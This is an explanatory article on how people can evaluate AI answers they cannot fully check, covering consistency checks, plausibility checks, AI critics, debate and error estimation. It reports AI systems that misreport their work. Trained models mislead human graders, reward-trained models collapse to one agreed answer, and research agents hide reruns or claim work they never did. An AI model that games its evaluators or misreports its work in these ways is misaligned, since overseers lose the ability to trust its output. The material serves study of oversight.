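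Improving one kind of consistency doesn't reliably improve others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question, its serious failures on opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but those on paraphrases rose from 13% to 17%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It improved on the checks it used to make the corrections, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on forecasting reduced the guaranteed profit a trader could make from its contradictions by 15% overall, but increased it by 46% for events and their opposites.

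Dragonevskiy trained small models against a program that looked for profitable bets. The profit from bets on a claim and its opposite fell about a hundredfold, but half of the first runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poorly calibrated confidence fixed this. A larger model was almost perfectly consistent but also almost totally confident on most questions, and the training did not correct its factual errors.

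The danger is clearest when agreement is the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At first, accuracy on new problems roughly doubled, and on two of three training sets it matched the peak reached by training with an answer key. On the third, accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps while agreement rose to its maximum, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem.

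*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded when its attempts at a science question agreed. Asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward.

Training on majority votes doesn't always fail this way. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on whether the errors in the votes push the model in a common direction across many questions. Shafayat and colleagues avoid the collapse by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. Without such problems, an evaluator who watches only the level of agreement will see it rise both while the model improves and while it gets worse.

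## Which errors do plausibility checks catch, and which do they miss?

A plausibility check catches only errors that make an answer look wrong. Evaluators often try such checks first because they take little effort and, unlike consistency checks, need only one answer.

### Five cheap checks

The two sides of an equation must have the same units. If an AI system says that a stone takes 2*h*/*g* to fall from a height *h*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, an evaluator can reject the formula without knowing why stones fall. Metres divided by metres per second squared gives seconds squared, which is not a unit of time. The right formula is √(2*h*/*g*). A units check would miss the error in √(*h*/*g*), which gives times that are 29% too short but still in seconds, because the missing 2 is a pure number and has no units.

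An order-of-magnitude check compares a figure with a rough estimate. Suppose the system advising a city on its hospital forecasts 4,000 emergency visits a day from the 80,000 people nearby. Those people would have to average about 18 visits each a year, so a planner can reject the forecast in a minute. But the planner would not notice the error in a forecast of 130 visits a day if the true number was 100, though the difference could decide how many beds the city pays for.

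Evaluators can also try special and extreme cases where they already know the answer. For example, a train travels to a town and back, going one way at a slower speed *s* and the other way at a faster speed *f*. Its average speed over the whole trip must satisfy three conditions. If the two speeds are equal, the average is that speed. If *s* is close to zero, the trip takes a very long time, so the average is also close to zero. If *f* is enormous, the fast leg takes almost no time, so the train covers twice the distance in about the time of the slow leg and the average is close to 2*s*.

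| Formula | Equal speeds | *s* close to zero | *f* enormous | Result for 20 and 80 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*s* + *f*)/2 | passes | fails | fails | 50 |
| 2*s* − *s*²/*f* | passes | passes | passes | 35 |
| 2*sf*/(*s* + *f*), the correct formula | passes | passes | passes | 32 |

For a train that covers the same distance at a slower speed *s* and then a faster speed *f*, the formula 2*s* − *s*²/*f* for average speed passes every test, has the right units, and always gives a result between the two speeds, but it is wrong. If the train travels 80 miles at 20 mph and another 80 at 80 mph, the formula gives 35 mph. The trip actually takes four hours plus one, so the train covers 160 miles in five hours, an average of 32 mph. Anyone can work out an ordinary case like this for a train, but on a hard problem the ordinary cases may be the ones nobody can work out.

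Checking an answer against known results has a similar weakness. When straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, they divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. The rule that each new point doubles the count fits all five results, but the maximum for six points is 31, not 32, and for ten it is 256, half of what the rule predicts. The check does catch real faults. Nicely found one in the Pentium when its totals disagreed with older ones. But the check can also reject a right answer when a discovery contradicts what people believe.

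An evaluator can check a written claim by looking up its sources. Confirming that a cited paper exists takes a minute, but checking that it supports the claim takes longer because the evaluator has to find the relevant passage. This can reveal, for example, that a claim about patients rests on a study of mice. Even if the citation is accurate, the claim may still be wrong because the source is mistaken or the AI left out others that disagree.

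### Why a better generator weakens these checks

All five checks measure how closely an answer resembles correct work, so they help only if wrong answers tend to look wrong. Suppose half the answers in a batch are right, and all of those pass. If one in five wrong answers also passes, 83% of the passing answers are right. If four in five wrong answers pass, the figure falls to 56%, slightly above the 50% you would get with no check.

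Plausibility checks catch a smaller share of errors when the generator is more capable, because it makes fewer of the slips that evaluators know to look for. As Bowkis and colleagues argued, training on human approval lowers that share further by rewarding answers that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) measured this effect by having people grade answers from models before and after such training, without telling them which was which. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

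The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One reward program imitated the judgments of people who had assessed such arguments without a time limit, and the other imitated the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The table gives false acceptances for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

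| | Reading, careful ratings | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptances | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the careful ratings, the evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

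Training made the errors harder to see. Before training, the reading model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards its wrong arguments were consistent, and some contained invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations from the passage. Looking up a quotation would expose an invented one, but not a real one that the model had picked because it was misleading. Wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test before training, but afterwards some passed every test the evaluator wrote.

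Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models were right more often than models rewarded for evaluators' approval, and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with seven billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The study also doesn't show how the evaluators would have done with an hour instead of three minutes. In later tests, much stronger models still gave misleading accounts of their work. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell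 the user, so over half of all the reports were misleading. In the runs with misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. These results don't compare models before and after training on approval, so they can't show whether that training caused the misleading reports.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers could instead reward a model for solutions that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on primary-school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways and were eventually unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with 45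 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from a less heavily trained model. Although rewarding correctness had made Wen's models less misleading, it evidently doesn't keep solutions readable.

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy sets a strong model, the *prover*, against a *verifier* with about a thousandth of its training compute. Each round has two steps:

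1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. They instruct the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier rates highly, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

The sneaky solutions then become training examples for the next verifier, so old tricks stop working and the prover has to be wrong in new ways. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an error most readers would catch. By the third round, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and so got 75 for the father's age. The arithmetic is right and 75 is a possible age, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

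After several rounds, the helpful prover got more answers right than the original model, and people could judge its solutions just as accurately. But it gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*. The sneaky role also seems to matter, because people became no better at judging the prover's solutions when the researchers rewarded it only for convincing the verifier. However, that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

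The method has a more serious limit for an evaluator who has no answer, because the training needs problems with known answers. A model that learns to write clearly on those problems may also do so on problems without an answer key, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test this. Training also became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and legibility stayed poor when the two models were the same size. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would fix both problems.

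*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a separate "translator" turn the solution into a form that is easier to check. The 2026 paper reports clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leaves measuring the improvement with human readers to future work. The translation also has to be faithful, unlike ChatGPT's Lean version of a faulty proof, which silently corrected the mistake.

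### Research papers that only look finished

AI agents can now produce whole research papers, and some of these mislead without stating anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training language models. Epoch compared their methods with a recent one devised by people, which neither model had seen. After allowing for how much Sol's method slowed training, Epoch credited it with 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's method brought no improvement.

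The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level. In its notes, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns. Both agents described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

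Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so an evaluator could confirm every number and still reach the wrong conclusion. Looking up the cited sources would not reveal one that had been left out. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method and never mentioned it. Epoch's staff had to read the agents' working records to catch these problems. An evaluator who has only the paper can at least ask for the number of runs and their average score.

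Other papers do contain false statements. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. For each original paper, a scientist who had worked on it listed what a good follow-up would have to establish, and the agents saw the list in advance. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed a basic integrity check, usually because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

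The grader was an AI system, GPT-6 Astra. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that Astra graded each submission four times and had to point to evidence for its verdicts. Astra was also one of the nine agents and had by far the best integrity record, passing on 11 of its 15 papers. It may have been the most careful agent, or it may have been lenient towards work like its own.

A paper can also be honest and still not answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. The people who had written the original papers graded the agents' versions as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1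 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented results and found none. The agents had dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. (In Lee and colleagues' test, the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 papers, but that check was stricter and also covered mismatches between a paper and its code.) The agents' mistakes were in their reasoning. One agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's input data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". When AI reviewers raised serious objections, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments, which made the papers sound more careful but didn't improve their answers.

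These are only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and had their own preferred approach to each question. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same failings. The graders had spent months on the same problem, an advantage most reviewers lack. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A page count, which takes almost no effort, would still have caught both papers, because they exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

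### Asking the authors to explain

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started to check authors' understanding as well as their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI tools now let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, every paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI for the slides but require a human author to give the talk and appear on screen.

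The organisers treat the video much as a careful evaluator treats any plausibility check. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, but a good talk cannot rescue a flawed paper, because the video is not allowed to correct an error or supply a missing proof. The check also takes little time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos run to about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, which can be less than the time needed to check one difficult proof.

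An author who cannot say why a step is true has probably not checked it, so a poor explanation is a good reason to check the proof more closely. A clear explanation shows that somebody has thought about the argument, but people can sincerely explain a wrong proof, and an author can rehearse a talk that an AI system drafted. Explanations can even mislead readers, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where every answer came with an argument.

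The rule can also reject correct work, such as the Riemann proof, which nobody could have explained when it appeared. This may be acceptable for STOC, whose organisers also want speakers at the meeting to be able to answer questions about their results.

A recording also lets the author decide which steps to talk about. In a live conversation the evaluator could choose the steps, but would need to know the subject well enough to pick the one where the proof is most likely to fail.

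## Can a second AI supply the expertise the evaluator lacks?

A second AI system can supply some of the missing expertise by pointing to a specific flaw that the evaluator can confirm. During a live talk about a difficult proof, for example, it could pick the weakest step for the evaluator to ask about. It helps much less when it finds no flaw, because the answer may be right or the second system may have missed the error too.

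### AI critics and false alarms

The simplest arrangement adds a *critic*, a model that reads an answer and lists possible errors. OpenAI built one called CriticGPT to help the contractors who graded ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, wrote down what each bug did and then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it.

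Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons when ChatGPT had made the error. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it reported imaginary bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, and longer critiques listed more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

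The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reread the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second readers who had no critique. Most of these answers were not code, so the critic's skill carried over to other tasks. But nobody had planted errors in these answers, so some of the lower ratings may come from readers who believed a mistaken critique.

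False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the critic is good. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic flags nine of them along with 18 of the 90 sound programs. Two-thirds of its 27 alarms are false. An evaluator who can run the input that supposedly triggers each bug will quickly learn which alarms are false. An evaluator who can't run it must either reject 18 sound programs or risk accepting nine faulty ones.

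More recent AI critics do well on scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models released in late 2025. In this table, a criticism counts as fully useful if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

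| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Fully useful criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| Each paper's weakest human reviewer | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers also listed minor points, so the limit may have raised the AI reviewers' share of useful criticisms. Still, about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. The scientists could recognise the wrong criticisms because they worked in the papers' subfields. An evaluator without that background could not tell which one in six or seven to ignore.

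### Interactive proofs

A critic's claim is easiest to use when the evaluator can test it without expertise. Computer scientists have studied an extreme version of this since the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a weak *verifier* questions a powerful *prover* and decides whether to accept its claim. The verifier bases its questions on random choices that the prover can't predict, as in Freivalds' test.

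Take two networks of six people. In the first, friendships form one ring of six, and in the second they form two rings of three. Both networks have six friendships, and everyone has two friends, but no renaming of the people turns one network into the other. This is obvious with six people. With thousands, the verifier may be unable to tell, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every pair of different networks. The verifier can still test a prover who says that two networks differ:

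1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. The verifier renames its people at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which network it came from.

If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover will always answer correctly. If they are the same apart from the names, the renamed copy contains no clue about the coin toss, so the prover has a 50% chance of being right in each round. A prover making a false claim would answer correctly in all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the verifier has strong evidence that the networks differ but hasn't learned how to tell them apart.

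This works because the verifier can ask a question that the prover can answer reliably only if the claim is true. Nobody knows of such a question for most claims that matter in practice, such as that one hospital site is better than another.

### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI system look for the weak point in the first system's answer. In a *debate*, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, a person or a model, decides between them.

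Chess shows why a second AI could help. A player working alone to check an engine's claim of forced checkmate may have far too many lines to read. If a second engine chooses the defender's replies, the player has to follow only one line and recognise the checkmate at the end. The claim is true if the second engine chose the best reply every time. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle every question in a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

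Real debaters are imperfect, and a verbal argument doesn't have a definitive result like checkmate in chess, so a judge may trust the wrong side, as both Deception Chess players sometimes did. Researchers have therefore tested how often debate leads judges to the right answer, usually comparing it with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one side.

How well debate works depends heavily on what the judge can see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two influential experiments from 2024. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and there debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. One explanation is that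 the debaters in the first experiment helped mainly by quoting passages the judge had never read. An evaluator who has a complete proof can already read every step and needs help judging whether the steps are correct.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that harder situation on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. In one of these three pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while the stronger model solved 62.5%. The improvement came mostly from fewer false acceptances,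 which fell by 7 to 10 points in the three pairings, while false rejections hardly changed.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less itself once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but an evaluator can test for both problems on questions with known answers. Letting the two sides rebut each other also added nothing, so a single critique was just as useful.

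Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar subjects in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and went from 51% to 49% with consultancy. The rise is encouraging because about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject, but 58% is only eight percentage points better than guessing. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but that rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

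Debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. The accuracy of AI judges matters because training requires many thousands of debates, and people are too slow to judge them all. Carro and colleagues also mention a 2026 experiment in which training through debate made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

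### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest side being able to find the flaw in a false argument, but an *obfuscated argument* has a flaw that neither side can find.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten enormous ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Nine of these ten claims are true. Bob knows that the number isn't prime, because a quick test can show this without revealing the factors. But to say which range contains a factor, he would have to find it. If the rules make him name a false claim, he has to guess. Alice can then split the range he names into ten more, and his chance of guessing correctly both times is 1 in 100. Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

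In this example the judge could also run the quick test, but most disputes have no such test. The judge hears a long argument with no visible flaw and an opponent who insists there is one somewhere. Siding with Alice rewards obfuscation, and siding with Bob means rejecting every long argument that somebody doubts, including correct ones.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with this. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, here 90%, and no longer has to name the false one. The judge can multiply these probabilities to get only a 35% chance that all ten claims are true, so the argument no longer supports Alice. She can pick one claim and argue that Bob's estimate is too low. But nine times out of ten the claim will turn out to be true, which is the rate Bob predicted, so she gains nothing on average.

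This protection can lead the judge to reject an honest prover's correct proof, because the method's guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusion would hold despite small errors in Bob's estimates. If a correct proof has 100 steps and Bob gives each one 99%, the product is 37%, and Alice may be unable to show that his estimates are too low. The method is so far a theoretical result, and Elasky and colleagues did not test it in their experiments.

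### Correct until refuted

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose treating an answer as correct until a critic convincingly refutes it. They call this *critique-resilient correctness* and use it to rank models on mathematics without an answer key:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The researchers keep the question only if no other model can refute that answer or show that the question is badly posed.
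2. Another model answers the question.
3. The first model accepts this answer or makes a specific complaint, such as a counterexample or a missing step. An answer too obscure to check counts as a failure.
4. The two models argue about the complaint, and other models vote on it. People decide only if the vote isn't unanimous.

Eight models gave 1,819 answers, and the models that had written the questions complained about 618 of them. The voting models unanimously upheld more than nine in ten of the complaints and left 44 for people with degrees in mathematics or computer science, who could use any tool, including AI. Counting earlier trials, these people spent about 90 hours judging 186 complaints, or roughly half an hour on each. The resulting ranking of the models closely matched their scores on three mathematics competitions.

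The ranking barely changed when weak models made the final decisions instead of people. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that people could judge critiques of systems much more capable than themselves. But people had decided only 44 of almost 1,900 results, so the ranking would hardly have changed even if the models had decided those quite differently. A separate check supports the claim better. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight models, answered only 16% of questions correctly but agreed with a much stronger model on 95% of critiques.

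An unrefuted answer shows only that these critics, in the time they had, found no fault that convinced the judges. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this, and measured part of the problem by looking for unrefuted answers to the same question that contradict each other. They found 160 contradictory pairs among 3,779, or 4%, and each contains at least one false acceptance. Between the strongest models, the contradiction rate was at most 0.4%, which may mean that almost all their unrefuted answers were right. But two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so the true number of false acceptances could be higher.

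### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If both miss the same five wrong answers, the evaluator gets two endorsements of each one.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to get a second opinion. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer without writing anything. A program records how probable the second model considered each *token*, a word or part of a word. Their main measure, *cross-model perplexity*, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. If both probabilities are 0.8, it is only 1.25. A high value suggests an error. In one example, a model says that the United States entered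 the Second World War in 1942, and the second model gives that year a low probability. (The right answer is 1941.)

Gorbett and Jana measured how often the second model's perplexity was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, with one of each picked at random. Chance would give 50%. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average was 73%, compared with 59% for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. A much stronger second model was no better than one of similar size from a different family. The highest figure they highlight, 90%, came from two models with seven billion parameters each.

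On trivia questions, where the model had to produce the answer itself, a stronger second model helped. The average was 78% for pairs with a large difference in accuracy and 59% for pairs with a small one. For two models of almost equal accuracy, it was 42%, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana's explanation is that models of similar size may lack the same facts, so the second model doesn't assign a low probability to the first one's mistakes.

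Even models of equal size sometimes differed in accuracy. In the pair that reached 90%, the first model answered 56% of the questions correctly and the second 72%. The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, so the study doesn't show whether a weaker model could check a stronger one. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters. On primary-school mathematics, having the second model solve the problem and comparing answers scored 90%, while perplexity scored 62%. Comparing answers is therefore the better choice for an evaluator with enough computing power.

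AI reviews of papers also suggest that models think alike. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21% of comparisons, while two human reviewers did so in only 3%. Most of the shared criticisms were correct, so this isn't direct evidence of shared errors, but it does suggest that three AI reviewers will differ less in how they read a paper than three people would. Together, the study's three AI reviewers made only 46% of the criticisms that the human reviewers had made.

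Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors will tend to coincide because models share training data and methods, and copies of one model also share weights. They don't measure the effect, but warn that it would make ten favourable AI reviews much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and that debate has no good way to account for this. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing another model for hidden goals might use a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to that model. An AI critic might notice this sooner than a person would, or might find the name as natural as the agent did.

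Using models from different companies probably helps, but the companies may train them on much of the same text. A different kind of check, such as running the program or repeating the measurement, is a safer second opinion.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

The verifier in a classical interactive proof never makes a mistake, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human verifiers who do. The person asks an AI system to support a fixed claim, checks one detail at a time and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Explanations that merely sound good don't count as evidence.

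Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out properly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does so. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Suppose *q* is 50%, as in Freivalds' test, and *c* is 95%. Suppose also that the AI system always supplies what the person needs when its claim is true.

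| Checks | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 52.5% | at least 95% |
| 5 | at most 4.0% | at least 77% |
| 10 | at most 0.2% | at least 60% |

More checks protect against false claims, but each one is another chance for the person to reject a true claim by mistake. Longer reviews can also tire people, which lowers *c*.

Several small checks can still be better than one large one. The paper compares redoing a matrix multiplication by hand with doing five rounds of Freivalds' test, given the same total effort. Under its assumed error rates, a person who redoes the multiplication can make a mistake and accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% for the five rounds.

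Random checks work badly when only a few of them would reveal the error. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and its only fault is that one speaker has to be in two rooms at 10:15. A random check has a 1% chance of picking the broken requirement. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, they need more than 300 random checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent.

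The paper also reports simulations with one model as prover and another as verifier, though the models asked questions freely and did not follow the rules behind these guarantees. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, the smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them. It accepted 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of its right ones, so Haiku's approval did not indicate that an answer was correct.

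No people took part in these simulations. To use the guarantees, an evaluator needs a reliable value for *c* that holds even when the AI system words its answers to make mistakes more likely. A person's average success rate on ordinary checks would not be enough.

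## How can evaluators measure the errors their checks miss?

An evaluator can estimate how many errors a check misses by running it on answers they already know are wrong. The estimate holds only if those errors are about as hard to spot as the ones in real work.

Evaluators need to know the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that pass. They can't work it out from the accepted answers alone. Suppose a check accepts 60 of 100 answers and never rejects a right one. The evaluator can't tell whether 60 of the answers were right and the check caught every error, or only 20 were right and it accepted 40 of the 80 wrong ones.

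### Planting errors

Suppose an editor plants 20 mistakes in a long report. A reviewer finds 16 of them, or 80%, along with 12 mistakes that were already there. If the reviewer also found 80% of the original mistakes, the report had 15 to begin with, and three of those are still in it.

A check that catches every error in a small sample can still miss many others. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that an AI checker found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs it received but also rejected three of 11 valid ones. A checker that misses a quarter of all errors would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that a check misses fewer than 1% of errors, an evaluator would have to see it catch about 300 in a row.

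Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than natural ones. Someone who plants a mistake usually changes one step of a sound argument, and the change tends to clash with what follows. For example, if they change a cost from £40 to £400 on page 3, the total on page 5 no longer adds up. An author who believed the cost was £400 would have used it in the total. Natural mistakes have also often survived the author's own checks.

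Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected both planted and naturally occurring errors. For programming, they had GPT-4 plant subtle bugs in working programs and kept only the bugs that GPT-4 later failed to notice. Human programmers still rejected 98% of the faulty programs. For medicine, they used GPT-4's own wrong answers to exam questions. The clinician who provided the human baseline rejected only 44% of these, although clinicians in the study typically spent about half an hour on each question.

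The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had favoured medical questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and because a programmer can prove a bug with one input that makes the program fail, while a clinician can't prove an error that way. Still, an evaluator who applied the programming figure to the medical answers would expect to miss 2% of the errors but would miss 56%.

Planting convincing mistakes takes effort. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists, most with doctorates, to write flawed solutions to science questions that could fool a non-expert with internet access. They had to change the answer options for 19 questions, usually because the specialists couldn't otherwise argue convincingly enough for a wrong answer.

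Evaluators can instead test their checks on natural errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested AI reviewers on withdrawn papers. But somebody had already found the errors in these papers, so evaluators can learn little from them about the errors everybody misses.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 10 of the first reviewer's 20, or half. If the second reviewer catches half of all errors, then 15 is half the total, which must be 30:

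20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so an estimated five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

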